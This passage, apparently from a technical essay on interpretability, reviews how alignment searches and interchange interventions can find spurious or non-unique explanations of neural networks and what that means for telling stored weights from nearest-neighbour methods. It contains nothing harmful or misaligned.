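The main worry about alignment searches is that they can succeed on a network that does not use the hypothesised algorithm. The standard search allows only rotations of the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the search may use any reversible transformation, then under a few assumptions any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the same task. The most important assumption is that different inputs always produce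 different activations. Each input can then be identified from its activations, so a flexible enough map can move them to values from which the remaining layers produce the desired answer.

They also showed this in practice. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the hypothesised variable was the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, the search reached 100% accuracy on language models whose parameters were still random. It also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that could not do the task. An MLP probe that succeeds on an untrained network has the same problem, and changing the activations instead of reading them doesn't solve it.

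Sutter and colleagues discuss two replies. The first is to allow only linear maps, which aligned well only after the model had learned the task. But this assumes that the model stores the variable linearly, and they know of no principled way to choose how complex a map should be. The second is to test the map on new cases. In one experiment, the alignment failed on names that weren't used in training. For weights, researchers could train the map on some directions of w and test it on others.

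Linear maps can mislead too. In a later paper, *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how a search can link two unrelated directions in the activations, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that pushes the output towards a certain answer. The first direction then appears to control the answer. With a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural, although gender has no such role in English or in any competent model of it.

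In a second, less obviously absurd example, Sutter and colleagues studied two-digit addition in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The search found a two-dimensional subspace that seemed to hold the carried 1, and swapping it changed the tens digit as expected. But when they removed the subspace, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as after removing random subspaces. They conclude that the subspace can control the answer but isn't necessary for addition. Removing a subspace is an imperfect test, though, because other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for what was removed.

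Researchers disagree about how much such findings matter. In an earlier dispute, which the same paper summarises, Makelov and others called similar effects illusions because the interventions used directions that have no effect on the output. Wu and others replied that a genuine representation can partly overlap with such directions, so an intervention that uses them is not necessarily wrong.

It is harder to mistake something else for a weight vector than for a yes-or-no variable, provided that the researcher intervenes before the query and then tries many queries. A direction that only favours + will push every query towards +, whereas logistic regression weights without a constant term must give x and −x opposite labels, both before and after the swap. In a model that votes, the swap might change a stored copy of the last example, but that would mainly affect queries close to that example.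 Running the same search on a transformer trained to do 1-NN would show how often the search succeeds when there are no weights to find.

### Several explanations for one network

Another objection is that even a strict test may accept several incompatible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. For two algorithms that compute XOR from simpler logical operations, they looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

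As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. That may be enough for someone who wants to know how a classifier will label unusual queries. It is less satisfactory for deciding whether a network runs a learning algorithm of its own, because two equally useful explanations could disagree on that point. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test and to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

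Another reply is that these networks are tiny and have little in common with language models. Méloux and colleagues accept the difference but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears in larger networks. They found 3,209 different sets of connections in the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and each set reproduced the behaviour of those layers.

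Some of this ambiguity doesn't affect the choice between weights and neighbours. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, but for our question it hardly matters which coordinates hold w. It also matters little whether a model reaches w by ten gradient steps or by some other procedure, if we only want to know whether it stores weights before it reads the query. Pairs such as stored weights and stored prototypes are harder to tell apart, because both pass the replacement and reuse tests. To separate them, researchers have to go back to prompts like A to E, where the two methods label (3, −3.5) differently.
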